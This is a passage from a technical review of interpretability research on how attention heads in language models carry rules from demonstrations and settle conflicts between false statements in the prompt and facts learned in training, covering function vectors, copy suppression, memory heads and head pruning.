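In Ye and colleagues' tests, the prompt contradicts a learned answer. The other studies in this section use ordinary tasks or arbitrary tokens, so they can show how a model carries a rule from the demonstrations to the question but give only indirect evidence of how that rule displaces a learned answer.

A *function vector* is a single vector, taken from a model's attention heads, that encodes the task in a set of demonstrations. Todd and colleagues described these vectors in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024), and Hendel and colleagues described them at about the same time in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023). In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt follow Todd and colleagues' method for finding the heads that produce function vectors.

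Take the task of naming a country's capital. The first step is to average each head's output over many prompts that demonstrate the task, which gives $\bar a$. The second is to shuffle the labels, so that Greece might come with Beijing and China with Athens. The third is to run a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$ with the output of head $a$ replaced by $\bar a$, and record how much this helps the right answer $y$:

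$$S(a) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's output score for $y$. Function vector heads are the heads with the highest scores across tasks. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task.

Yin and Steinhardt added these vectors to the residual stream a third of the way through each of 12 models, again on prompts with shuffled labels. In most of the models, this raised accuracy close to its level with correct demonstrations, though it failed in Pythia-2.8B. For example, the vector for capitals can make a model answer "Cairo" for Egypt even though the prompt contains no usable example.

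The shuffled prompts contain false statements, but their labels follow no consistent rule, so the context supports no alternative answer to "Cairo". If anything, this method selects heads that restore the prior answer, since a head that carries "name the capital" supports what the model learned in training. A head that carries "add one" works against it.

Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, traced how Gemma-2 2B assembles this task information. They let information flow only along chosen routes between positions in the prompt. In the simplest arrangement, each demonstration's input feeds its own output, and the last position receives information from all the outputs. This preserved at least 85% of the model's accuracy on three tasks but less than 60% on naming capitals and capitalising words. With ten demonstrations, adding routes from earlier demonstrations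 to later ones brought every task to at least 90%. Function vector heads mostly handled the final step, from the demonstrated outputs to the last position.

### One mechanism or two

Function induction heads read from the same places as function vector heads, and their outputs also have an effect in another prompt, but they are different heads. Ye and colleagues compared the six function induction heads in Llama-2 (7B) with the ten strongest function vector heads that Todd and colleagues had reported. The function induction heads are in layers 29 to 31 of the model's 32, while the function vector heads are in layers 9 to 16.

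Ye and colleagues suggest that function induction is a special case of the function vector mechanism that appears only when a task has a second step for the late layers to perform. The depths of the heads are consistent with this, since a vector that encodes "name the capital" has to be available early enough for later layers to look up the capital, while "add one" is useful only after the model has computed the sum.

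One mechanism may also feed the other, with middle-layer heads identifying the task and passing it to the late heads. The tracing in Gemma-2 gives this little support because it revealed no middle-layer heads feeding the function induction heads, though it could have missed many small contributions. In Llama-2, one head in layer 16 exceeded the 2% cutoff, but its attention matched none of the groups, and Ye and colleagues treated it as noise.

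Llama-2 is a poor model for testing whether the two sets of heads are separate, because it rarely gives the altered sum. The function vector heads were also identified using one-step tasks, so some of the separation may reflect the choice of tasks. A better comparison would use Todd and colleagues' method to score every head in Llama-3 on off-by-one addition. For now, the evidence suggests that two sets of heads play similar roles at different depths, but it is not known whether they depend on each other.

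### Which heads matter, and which come first

Function vector heads and ordinary induction heads are easier to compare, because Yin and Steinhardt measured both in the same 12 models. Seven of the models had no head in the top 2% on both scores, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15%. The two scores are still correlated. A typical function vector head ranks around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and a typical induction head ranks similarly on the function vector score.

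This correlation can make ablation results misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the strongest induction heads without regard to overlap, accuracy after ten demonstrations fell more than when they removed random heads. In the larger models, most of the extra loss came from heads that also had high function vector scores. Removing function vector heads while keeping the induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. The two kinds of head mattered about equally only in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters.

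Yin and Steinhardt also followed both kinds of head through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function vector scores had started with high induction scores, which then declined. They found no head that changed in the other direction.

They offer two explanations. Learning induction may help a model later learn the more complex function vector mechanism, or the heads that seem to change may perform both functions, with induction becoming harder to detect as their attention spreads out. They favour the first, partly because heads with high function vector scores and low induction scores still matter a great deal. But some function vector heads never had high induction scores, so not all of them need to start as induction heads. Few-shot accuracy also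 started to rise when the induction heads appeared, well before the function vector heads did. This evidence is based on timing, and changing the training itself would be a stronger test.

### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, made such a change with a method called Hapax, which leaves a token out of the training loss if it completes a pair of tokens that already occurred together in the same context. If "Ingrid Solheim" appears twice, the second "Solheim" doesn't count toward the loss. The model still receives the whole text as input, but learning to copy does little to lower its loss. They trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with Hapax, which excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss.

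Hapax copied much less than the ordinary model, with 66% lower accuracy on repeated random tokens by the end of training. The smaller amount of training signal was not the reason. A third model, which ignored an equal number of randomly chosen tokens, repeated random tokens with 93.5% accuracy after 5,000 steps, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for Hapax.

The researchers then gave both models 34 *abstractive* tasks, in which the model must apply a rule, such as country to capital, instead of copying the answer from a passage. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears in a demonstration by chance. The researchers therefore ran each task again with demonstrations that never contained the right answer.

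| Average accuracy (%), five demonstrations | Ordinary training | Hapax |
|---|---|---|
| All 34 tasks, answer may appear in the prompt | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| All 34 tasks, answer never appears | 15.1 | 22.1 |
| Three sentence-level tasks, answer may appear | 39.2 | 9.4 |
| Three sentence-level tasks, answer never appears | 4.7 | 18.1 |

Overall, Hapax did about as well as ordinary training when the answer could appear in the prompt, and better when it could not. With the answer excluded, Hapax did better on 26 of the 28 tasks where the difference was statistically significant. Both models began to learn these tasks at similar points in training. Abstract in-context learning therefore still develops when training discourages copying.

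The sentence-level tasks show how heavily an ordinary model can rely on labels in the prompt. It may rely on them for flipped labels too, since the answer that fits the context nearly always appears in the prompt. A Hapax model might follow flipped labels less readily and still learn off-by-one addition, but the experiments included no task that contradicts what the model learned in training.

The results also weaken the idea that function vector heads need induction heads in order to develop. Only one of the Hapax model's 128 heads ever scored above 80% on the attention test for induction, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and there was no sudden jump in scores. Six of its ten highest-scoring heads made the model less likely to predict the token that an induction head would copy. Function vector heads still developed and still mattered for the abstractive tasks.

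They do not refute it, however. Şahin and colleagues reduced induction without eliminating it, so weak induction heads may have been enough. Some of the remaining induction may come from the random starting weights. When they copied the output of a layer containing previous-token heads into an untrained model, the highest induction score in its later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that responded most were among the strongest induction heads at the end of ordinary training. The runs also stopped at step 19,900, soon after function vector heads appear in Pythia models, which use the same training set-up. Both models had low accuracy, especially on translation, where the ordinarily trained model scored 4.3% and the Hapax model scored 6.1%. A larger pair of models and two more training runs gave similar results.

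### A rule circuit that precedes accuracy

If few-shot accuracy can rise before the heads behind it are fully developed in training, something similar might happen within a prompt as demonstrations accumulate. Two studies look at simple rules with no prior answer to override. Ye and colleagues describe work by Hu and colleagues (2025), who used prompts such as "5 → 8, 1 → 4, 2 →", where the model has to infer "add three". An arrow has no fixed arithmetic meaning, so the answer 5 contradicts nothing the model learned in training. They too examined how different heads contribute different parts of one function, by separating the activations into subspaces. Heads therefore also combine partial signals when the prompt doesn't conflict with training.

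*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) uses patterns of three arbitrary tokens. Under one rule, the third token repeats the first (ABA), and under the other it repeats the second (ABB). The tokens change from one demonstration to the next, so a model can't rely on their meaning or on a memorised sequence. Earlier work had found a three-stage circuit for this task. *Abstraction* heads record the role of each token in the demonstrations, *symbolic induction* heads carry the rule to the last position, and *retrieval* heads fetch the token that the rule selects.

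Gemma-2 2B completed 17% of ABA patterns correctly after one demonstration, 93% after four and 99% after ten. Over the same range, the effects of individual heads grew up to eightfold, but the heads with the largest effects stayed largely the same. Llama-3.1-8B behaved similarly, while the ranking of heads in Qwen3-4B shifted more.

Wessel then copied the heads' outputs from prompts with ten demonstrations into prompts with fewer. With one demonstration, Gemma-2's accuracy on ABA rose from 17% to 88%. With none, replacing the outputs of only 16 of the model's 208 heads raised accuracy from 1% to 56%. Copying only the retrieval heads' outputs gave 18%, so the improvement did not come simply from copying a finished answer from the ten-demonstration prompt.

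A function vector also worked without demonstrations, raising accuracy on ABA from 1% to 86% when Wessel added it at 25 times its original size. Without this scaling, accuracy reached only 2%. Most of the gain depended on the retrieval heads, since accuracy fell to 13% when Wessel zeroed them. Zeroing the symbolic induction heads reduced it only to 65%, and on ABB it made no difference. The vector can therefore replace much of what the symbolic induction heads supply, but later parts of the model still have to apply the rule. Ye and colleagues suggest a similar division for "+1".

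Wessel concludes that demonstrations strengthen a circuit that already exists in the model's weights instead of assembling a new one. The patching results support this better than the head measurements do. Wessel measured the heads only on prompts that the model answered correctly, so finding the circuit when the model's accuracy was 17% does not show that it was active on the 83% of prompts the model got wrong. The patching tests were not limited in this way, and they show that the later stages can work on prompts where the model would normally fail.

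Evidence from off-by-one addition in Gemma-2 (9B) is consistent with this. Ye and colleagues identified six heads using prompts with four demonstrations, when the model usually failed to give the altered sum. The same heads proved necessary with 16 demonstrations, when the model usually gave that sum. The researchers did not measure how the heads' effects grew between four and 16 demonstrations, so it is unclear whether more demonstrations strengthen "+1" or weaken the ordinary sum.

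## A false statement about a known fact

A single false sentence in the prompt can also change a model's answer. In the prompt "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", the prior answer is "Warsaw" and the context answer is "London". The model can produce the context answer by copying it from the prompt, without inferring a pattern.

The two answers reach the last position by different routes. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) adopts an account of recall from earlier work, in which early MLP layers add facts about the subject to the residual stream at "Poland", and later attention heads pick out the relevant fact and write it to the last position. Some of the knowledge may also be in the heads. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that L9H8 in GPT-2 small (head 8 in layer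 9, counting from zero) maps countries to capitals even when given only the embedding of the country's name. Copying is simpler because a head only has to attend to "London" and write that word's identity to the last position. Both routes add to the same vector there, and the word with the higher total logit becomes the more likely prediction.

The routes can share components. L10H0, another head that helps recall capitals, is also active in tasks that depend on the prompt alone. Ortu and colleagues found that it is among the heads that promote false words most strongly.

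### A memory head for capitals

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, paired 248 countries with false capitals to make 62,992 prompts like the one about Poland. They let GPT-2 and Pythia models write a full sentence and checked which city it contained. The more often a country appeared in Pythia's training text, the more often the model gave the real capital. The models were less likely to replace the real capital with a common false one, such as Beijing, than with a rare one, such as Palikir. Larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, gave the real capital more often, which is the opposite of the size trend for flipped labels. This trend evidently didn't continue, since most of the newer models in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* followed a contradicting passage almost every time.

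To find the heads responsible, Yu and colleagues measured each head's direct contribution to the logit difference. If head $h$ writes the vector $o_h$ to the residual stream at the last position, and $u_{\text{Warsaw}}$ and $u_{\text{London}}$ are the two words' vectors in the output matrix, the contribution is

$$o_h\cdot(u_{\text{Warsaw}} - u_{\text{London}})$$

A *memory head* has a consistently positive score, and a *context head* has a consistently negative one. The researchers used 200 examples to choose one head of each kind from the 384 in Pythia-1.4B, then multiplied a chosen head's value vectors by a constant to make it stronger or weaker.

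With its memory head at normal strength, Pythia-1.4B gave the false capital on 26% of prompts and the real one on 43%. Most of its other answers repeated the country's name. When Yu and colleagues multiplied the memory head's values by a negative number, the model gave the false capital on 86.2% of prompts and the real one on 4%. Strengthening the head raised the rate of real capitals only to 50%, perhaps because MLP layers hold much of the knowledge.

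A negative multiplier reverses a head's effect rather than just removing it. The intervention also changed the form of the answers. The share that began with "The capital of" and the country's name rose from about 13% to about 91%, and after the intervention 92% of the answers in this form gave the false capital. Yu and colleagues suspect that weakening the head makes the model attend more to the prompt and copy from it. If so, the model may have given "London" because it had started repeating the first sentence, not because it had lost access to "Warsaw".

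The words the memory head promotes most strongly are largely geographical, so it is also not a general store of facts. On CounterFact, a dataset that also covers companies, people and dates, the same interventions made both the prior answer and the context answer less frequent.

### Two heads that attend to the false word

Ortu and colleagues built their prompts from CounterFact. A typical one is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", where the prior answer is "Apple". In tests on 10,000 prompts per model, the prior answer ranked above the false word about 4% of the time in GPT-2 small and 30% of the time in Pythia-6.9B.

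The researchers applied the logit lens to each head's output at the last position. In GPT-2 small, attention layers affected the outcome more than MLP layers did, and layers 0 to 4 had almost no effect. Several heads, including L9H9 and L10H0, strongly favoured "Google". Two heads, L10H7 and L11H10, strongly favoured "Apple" and accounted for about 70% of the total contribution towards that answer.

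L10H7 and L11H10, which favour "Apple", attend mainly to "Google", as the heads that copy it do, rather than to "iPhone", where the model stores facts about the product. Unlike the copying heads, they lower the logit of "Google", and they do so more than any other head, while giving "Apple" no special support. The logit difference alone can't show this, because it rises by one whether a head raises the logit of "Apple" by one or lowers that of "Google" by one. The scores that Yu and colleagues used to identify memory heads have the same ambiguity.

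Lowering the false word's logit restores the prior answer only if the prior answer has the second-highest logit. Suppose the false word, "Google", has a logit of 15, the prior answer, "Apple", has 14, and "Microsoft" has 13. Subtracting 2 from the logit for "Google" makes "Apple" the top prediction. If "Microsoft" had started at 14.5, the same change would have made "Microsoft" the top prediction instead.

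When Ortu and colleagues ablated both heads, the share of factual answers in GPT-2 small fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. Most of the few factual answers therefore depended on these heads, although at normal strength they seldom outweighed the heads that copy. The researchers then restored the heads and multiplied their attention to the false word by five, after the softmax so that attention to other words stayed the same. This raised the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised its share from 30% to 50%.

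### How copy suppression works

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) had already examined L10H7 on ordinary web text, where it mostly lowers the probability of words the model is about to repeat. They illustrate this with the phrase "All's fair in love and".

1. Earlier layers predict that a word from the text will come again, in this case "love".
2. L10H7 forms its query from this prediction. The query matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends there.
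3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more likely to win.

The head's weights support the last two steps. For 95.72% of the words and word parts in the vocabulary, a query built from the prediction of a token matched that token's own key better than any other. For 84.70%, attending to a token put it among the ten whose logits fell the most. McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does apart from these two operations. They measured how much of its effect remained with

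$$1-\frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

where $D_{\text{kept}}$ is the average divergence from the full model's predictions when only the two operations are left, and $D_{\text{removed}}$ is the divergence when mean ablation removes the head's direct effect altogether. The result was 76.9%.

The same steps explain the iPhone prompt. Other heads copy "Google" from the first sentence, and L10H7 finds the word they are promoting and lowers its logit. L10H7 doesn't need information about who developed the iPhone.

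L10H7 and L11H10 are also the two heads that made the right name less likely in Wang and colleagues' sentences about Mary and John. Both heads suppress copying, and the right answer in those sentences is a name copied from the prompt. In the iPhone prompt the copied word is false, so suppressing it makes the correct answer more likely.

Copy suppression also explains some of the compensation that makes ablation hard to interpret. When researchers ablate the heads that copy a name, the suppressing heads have less to suppress, so the name's logit partly recovers. This accounted for 39% of the compensation McDougall and colleagues measured after ablating the three name movers. Wang and colleagues had suspected that models learn to compensate because of dropout, but Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, also show copy suppression, though more weakly. The two suppressing heads also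 compensate for each other, so ablating both, as Ortu and colleagues did, is a better test than ablating either alone.

Researchers don't know why such heads form. The heads may correct overconfidence, since L10H7 spreads the model's probability over more words, or they may counteract earlier heads that copy too readily.

### False words or any repeated word?

Ortu and colleagues note that their results agree with copy suppression, but they also describe strengthening the two heads as strengthening a factual mechanism. The heads might therefore suppress words that the model treats as false, or any word it is about to copy. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested these two possibilities in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* by making the first sentence true, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Strengthening the heads should not change the probability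 of "Apple" if they suppress only falsehoods, but should lower it if they suppress copying in general.

The true answer did become less common. GPT-2 small gave it less than 90% of the time when Campregher and colleagues multiplied the heads' attention by five, and less than 70% when they multiplied it by ten. Pythia-6.9B also gave it less than 70% of the time when they multiplied attention by ten, and most of its other answers were "the" or "also". Strengthening random heads in the same layers of GPT-2 small had no comparable effect on the original prompts.

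This is good evidence that the heads also suppress true words, but not that they suppress true and false words equally. At a factor of five, GPT-2 small still gave the true answer on most prompts, whereas in the original experiment the false word stopped being the top prediction on about half of the prompts where it had been. The true word is supported by both recall and copying, so it should be harder to displace even if the heads suppress both words equally. Comparing how much the heads lower each word's logit at normal strength would show whether they do. But the analysis of L10H7's weights, its role in the name task and the test with true statements all fit general copy suppression, and nothing in these experiments requires the head to detect that a statement is false.

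The dataset also made the recovery of facts look more impressive than it was. In 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contains the answer, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". When the heads' attention was multiplied by ten, GPT-2 small gave the prior answer on 71% of these prompts but on only 23% of the rest. On 45% of the rest it gave neither answer, as expected if the heads remove the copied word without supplying a replacement. Many of GPT-2 small's apparent recalls may therefore have been copied from the subject's name. Pythia-6.9B depended less on such hints. On prompts without them, its share of factual answers still rose from about 30% to about 40%.

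In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found another flaw. Ortu and colleagues had meant to keep only facts that each model could complete correctly without the false statement, but GPT-2 small ranked the right word first on only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, and Pythia-6.9B on 9,137. For nearly half of the GPT-2 prompts, the answer treated as the model's prior was not the one it would have given. After removing the prompts that did not meet the criterion, Dotsinski and colleagues still reproduced the main results on heads in both models.

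### Wording, subject and model size

In the "Redefine" prompts, the second sentence repeats the first sentence exactly, up to the missing answer. This repetition is ideal for an ordinary induction head and might be the main reason the false word wins. Dotsinski and colleagues tested GPT-2 small with other opening words and with a question in place of the repeated sentence ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:"). The table counts only the prompts on which the model gave the prior or the false answer, and shows the share with the prior answer. For the last column, the researchers multiplied the attention from heads L10H7 and L11H10 to the false word by five.

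| Prompt | Normal strength | Heads strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| "Redefine:" | 5.0% | 46.1% |
| "Review:" | 1.9% | 30.8% |
| "Fact Check:" | 3.4% | 32.1% |
| "Validate:" | 6.3% | 50.2% |
| "Redefine:", then a question | 49.8% | 94.0% |

Asking a question instead of repeating the sentence had about as much effect as strengthening the heads. Changing the opening word had much less effect, and "Fact Check:" made GPT-2 small slightly more likely to repeat the falsehood. The 94.0% figure excludes about 1,400 of the 4,329 prompts because the strengthened model gave neither answer on them. When those are included, the model gave the prior answer on 64% of prompts.

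Campregher and colleagues saw the same effect of repetition when they changed the grammar. GPT-2 small gave the prior answer on 45 of 10,000 prompts when both sentences had the form "Consider iPhone. It was developed by", and on 2,186 when only the first sentence did. Yu and colleagues had also used a question, which may be one reason their model gave the real capital much more often than GPT-2 small gave the prior answer in the "Redefine" prompts.

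The heads' importance also depends on the kind of answer. In GPT-2 small, strengthening L10H7 and L11H10 made the fact the more common answer in only three subject areas (vehicles, computers, and internet and telecoms). The vehicle and computer prompts mostly ask who makes a product whose name includes the maker's name. Dotsinski and colleagues found smaller effects on a second dataset, but only 228 of its prompts passed their filter.

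Campregher and colleagues found that one head in Pythia-6.9B, L24H5, supports the false word when the answer is a place and the fact when the answer is a language. Its average contribution over all the prompts is close to zero, so a search for heads with large average effects would miss it. The heads in GPT-2 small vary in strength between categories, but each mostly supports either the false word or the fact. Campregher and colleagues take this difference as a sign that larger models have more specialised heads, but they call for tests on several sizes of one model family because these two models also differ in architecture and training.

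Llama 3.1 8B fits the pattern less well. Dotsinski and colleagues found one head that clearly promotes the false word, while support for the fact was spread over many heads. Switching off that head, or strengthening the two that most promoted the fact, raised the factual answer's share only from 15% to 22%. The computation may be more widely distributed in this model, or the logit lens may have missed the important heads. About half of the two answers' final logits appeared in the last layer, and the researchers could not explain why.

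### Any word in the prompt becomes more likely

A false statement also makes its key word more likely simply by containing it. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, call this effect *contextual entrainment*. They placed different kinds of text before factual questions and recorded the logits of chosen words in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models. Before a question about the colour of a mango's flesh, the text could be a sentence about bananas, a statement about Canada's capital or the single random word "Promotion". In every case, the logit and probability of the word from the added text rose. The probability usually started between 0.00001 and 0.001 and rose by a factor of 10 to 100, so most of these words remained unlikely answers.

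Ordinary induction cannot explain the effect of the random words, because nothing in the mango question repeats a word that came before "Promotion". Niu and colleagues trained a mask that switches attention heads on and off to find the ones involved. They identified 3 to 10% of the heads, and zeroing these greatly weakened the effect and brought the output close to what the model gives without the added text.

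The content of the text still matters. Before a question about which continent Greece is in, "Japan is in Africa" raised the logit of "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raised the logit of "Asia". This is hard to explain as the model believing what it reads, since a model that weighed the statements by plausibility should discount the false one.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the test to whole sentences in 26 models from seven families. They measured how much a sentence's average log-probability per token rises when it has already appeared in the prompt:

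$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log p(c_i\mid c,q,c_{<i})-\log p(c_i\mid q,c_{<i})\big]$$

Here $c$ is the sentence, $c_1$ to $c_n$ are its tokens, $c_{<i}$ are the tokens before $c_i$, and $q$ is the question. The probability rose even for false statements about the subject of the question, such as "Tokyo is part of France" before "Which country is Tokyo in?". The effect shrank as models grew, and switching off 2 to 4% of heads reduced it without harming performance on the task. However, the model is given the start of the sentence before the next token is scored, so once its answer contains "Tokyo is part of", an induction head can find the same words in the prompt and raise the probability of "France". The sentence scores therefore probably combine induction with the broader effect that Niu and colleagues found.

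Given these results, a rise in the probability of a false answer is not enough to show that a model has accepted a false statement. If "London" becomes more probable after "The capital of Poland is London", part of the increase would occur after any mention of London. A useful control would be "The capital of Peru is London", which also calls London a capital but doesn't mention Poland. Any further increase with the Polish version would show that the model connects London with Poland, though the model could still be copying from the matching sentence.

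A stricter test would ask for something that follows from the false statement but isn't in the prompt. If the prompt says that Poland's capital is London, the test could ask which river runs through Poland's capital, because a model can't answer "the Thames" just by copying "London". *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* found that models often fail at this kind of reasoning, so repeating a false statement is poor evidence that a model will use it as a fact.

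## Heads that favour the prompt and heads that favour memory

Yu and colleagues adjusted one memory head or one context head in a single model. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) scored every head in eight models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters and removed the heads in groups. Their prompts also named a false capital, as in "The capital of France is Rome. Q: What is the capital of France? A:". They kept only the countries whose capital the model could name without the false sentence, so each prompt contradicted an answer the model had already learned.

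An initial experiment in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J blocked attention from the last position to different parts of the prompt. Blocking the question's words mattered in earlier layers, and blocking the first sentence mattered in later ones. In cases where GPT-2 XL answered "Paris", blocking "Rome" in those later layers made "Paris" more likely, while blocking the first "France" made it less likely. The last position therefore seems to take in the question first and then collect both candidate answers.

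### Scoring and pruning the heads

Jin and colleagues used path patching with two altered prompts to find the heads that collect each answer. One prompt replaces "Rome" with a placeholder for an unknown word, so the model has no false capital to copy. The other keeps "Rome" but replaces both mentions of "France", so the model can't recall "Paris" but can still copy "Rome" from the matching sentence.

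They then reran the original prompt with every head held at its original output except one, which took its output from an altered prompt. With the first altered prompt, the head's context score is

$$S_c = \big[P(\text{Rome})-P(\text{Paris})\big]_{\text{original}} - \big[P(\text{Rome})-P(\text{Paris})\big]_{\text{patched}}$$

averaged over the prompts. Suppose the difference is 0.30 in the original run and −0.05 after patching. The score is then 0.35, which means that the head supports "Rome". The memory score uses the second altered prompt and swaps the two cities.

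To make a model rely on memory, Jin and colleagues zeroed the heads with the lowest memory scores, usually about 5% of all heads. To make it rely on the prompt, they zeroed those with the lowest context scores. The table shows how often the models gave the intended answer to the questions about capitals.

| Model | Prior answer, before and after pruning for memory | Context answer, before and after pruning for the prompt |
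|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 59.2% → 97.9% | 40.8% → 68.9% |
| GPT-J | 37.5% → 93.3% | 62.5% → 99.3% |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 46.3% → 98.1% | 53.7% → 97.4% |
| Average of eight models | 49.7% → 93.7% | 50.3% → 88.8% |

This gives much stronger control than Yu and colleagues got by strengthening their memory head, and it can favour either the prompt or memory. But the heads removed to favour the prompt may not all recall facts. A head that suppresses copying would also have a low context score, and removing it would make "Rome" more likely too.

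The same heads had weaker effects on other kinds of fact. When Jin and colleagues pruned heads in Llama-2 (13B) to favour memory and asked which continent a country is in, the share of context answers fell from 93.3% to 45.4%, but the share of prior answers rose only from 5.6% to 11.9%. More than 40% of the answers were neither, so removing one source of answers evidently does not guarantee that the model will use the other. In OPT-1.3B, pruning to favour the prompt was meant to raise the share of context answers, but on the continent questions it lowered that share from 80.8% to 44.1%.

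Jin and colleagues suggest that memory heads and context heads may have mutually exclusive roles in a conflict, but one of their experiments complicates this. When the prompt contained both a true and a false statement about a country's capital, GPT-2 XL gave the true capital 97.6% of the time. Blocking attention indicated that the model copied the answer from the true statement instead of recalling it from the country's name. What the model learned in training may therefore affect which part of the prompt it copies.

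### Heads whose effect changes with the prompt

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested whether heads keep their roles when the false claim is more elaborate. They compared a single false sentence with a coherent passage that supports the same falsehood with invented evidence. Averaged over six kinds of fact, Gemma (2B) gave the true answer 11.3% of the time after the single sentence but only 0.2% after the passage.

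Researchers zeroed individual heads in Gemma and ranked them by how much this raised the probability of the context's answer when the context was a single false sentence. When the context was a passage, zeroing two of the top four heads lowered that probability instead.

| Head removed | Context answer, after one sentence | Context answer, after a passage | Prior answer, after one sentence | Prior answer, after a passage |
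|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 0) | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| (15, 6) | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| (9, 3) | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| (13, 5) | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

Li and colleagues call these four "context heads", although a head whose removal makes the context answer more likely would usually be called a memory head. The choice of name does not affect the reversal in the last two rows. Removing head (9, 3) would make Gemma more likely to follow a false sentence but less likely to follow a false passage.

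Li and colleagues conclude that influential heads contribute to memory and context at once, which they call superposition. The table supports a slightly weaker claim, that a head's net effect depends on the prompt. Jin and colleagues held all the other heads fixed, so their scores measure mostly direct effects, whereas Li and colleagues let later heads respond to the removal. Head (9, 3) might therefore write much the same information in both cases in the table while later heads use it differently.

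The effects of removing several heads are not additive. Li and colleagues took heads whose individual removal made the prior answer more likely, then removed increasing numbers of them together on prompts with a false passage. The probability of the prior answer rose from 0.03 to 0.12 with one head removed and to 0.24 with three, but fell to 0.14 with ten.

### Why pruning can remove the wrong answer

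Li and colleagues explain this with a two-layer transformer with one head per layer. It recalls the answer associated with a subject and completes repeated pairs by induction. The first head is a previous-token head. The second can either attend to the subject and write the associated fact or act as an induction head. When the prompt contradicts a learned fact, both behaviours apply.

Let $C_1$ and $C_2$ be the second head's attention scores for the token to copy and for the subject, and let $C_3$ and $C_4$ be how strongly it writes the copied token and the recalled fact. The softmax makes attention proportional to the exponential of the score, so the model gives the recalled fact if

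$$e^{C_1}C_3 < e^{C_2}C_4$$

and copies otherwise. If the head writes both equally strongly, with $C_1 = 2$ and $C_2 = 1$, copying wins by 7.4 to 2.7.

Both heads now look like context heads, because both contribute to copying. But if we remove the first, the second no longer receives information about which token followed the earlier occurrence, so it attends to the subject instead and becomes a memory head. If we also remove the second head because it contributed to copying in the original run, we lose the fact that the intervention was supposed to recover.

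This shows that one head can do both jobs, and Li and colleagues prove that gradient descent can produce such a head under simplifying assumptions. But the model has only one head in its second layer, so that head has to do both. A large model could divide the jobs between heads, so the toy example explains how pruning might fail but doesn't show how common such heads are.

To fix this, they run the model twice. They use four examples to choose about five heads whose effects go in the desired direction for every type of prompt. The first run records these heads' outputs, and the second adds scaled copies of them, or subtracts them if the scale is negative. In the toy model, subtracting removes what the second head wrote while copying but keeps the fact it recalls in the second run.

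The table shows how often the models gave the true answer, averaged over the six kinds of fact. The pruning results use Jin and colleagues' method, with 200 examples to choose heads.

| Model and prompt | Unmodified | Pruned | Scaled in one run | Scaled in two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (2B), no false statement | 78.1 | 61.2 | 76.7 | 79.1 |
| Gemma (2B), one false sentence | 11.3 | 41.1 | 59.4 | 75.3 |
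| Gemma (2B), false passage | 0.2 | 42.4 | 52.7 | 73.4 |
| Llama-2 (7B), no false statement | 82.5 | 80.6 | 80.2 | 82.2 |
| Llama-2 (7B), one false sentence | 25.9 | 82.0 | 74.4 | 82.5 |
| Llama-2 (7B), false passage | 0.2 | 54.5 | 71.1 | 83.0 |

The last two columns give the fairest comparison because they differ only in the second run. For Gemma, the second run adds 16 points on single sentences and 21 on passages. For Llama-2, pruning does nearly as well as the new method on single sentences but much worse on passages.

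Pruning also lowered Gemma's accuracy by 17 points when the prompt contained no falsehood, and its accuracy on questions about book authors fell from 73.0% to 33.3%. Jin and colleagues had warned that the pruned heads might have other functions, and noted that they had not measured how pruning affected a model's general abilities.

### A single direction that sets reliance on the prompt

If a head's role depends on its input, something earlier in the model may help determine that role. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for such a signal using prompts that contained a false statement as context, a question, and an instruction either to ignore the context or to listen only to it. They counted the model as correct on a pair of prompts only if it gave the answer it learned in training when told to ignore the context, and the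 context's answer when told to listen only to it.

They fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B on this task, then copied attention outputs at the last position between prompts that differed only in the instruction. Copying the outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction. But when they switched the model to the context answer, that answer stayed improbable in the intermediate layers until after layer 24. This suggests that layers 12 to 16 encode which source to use and that later layers retrieve the answer.

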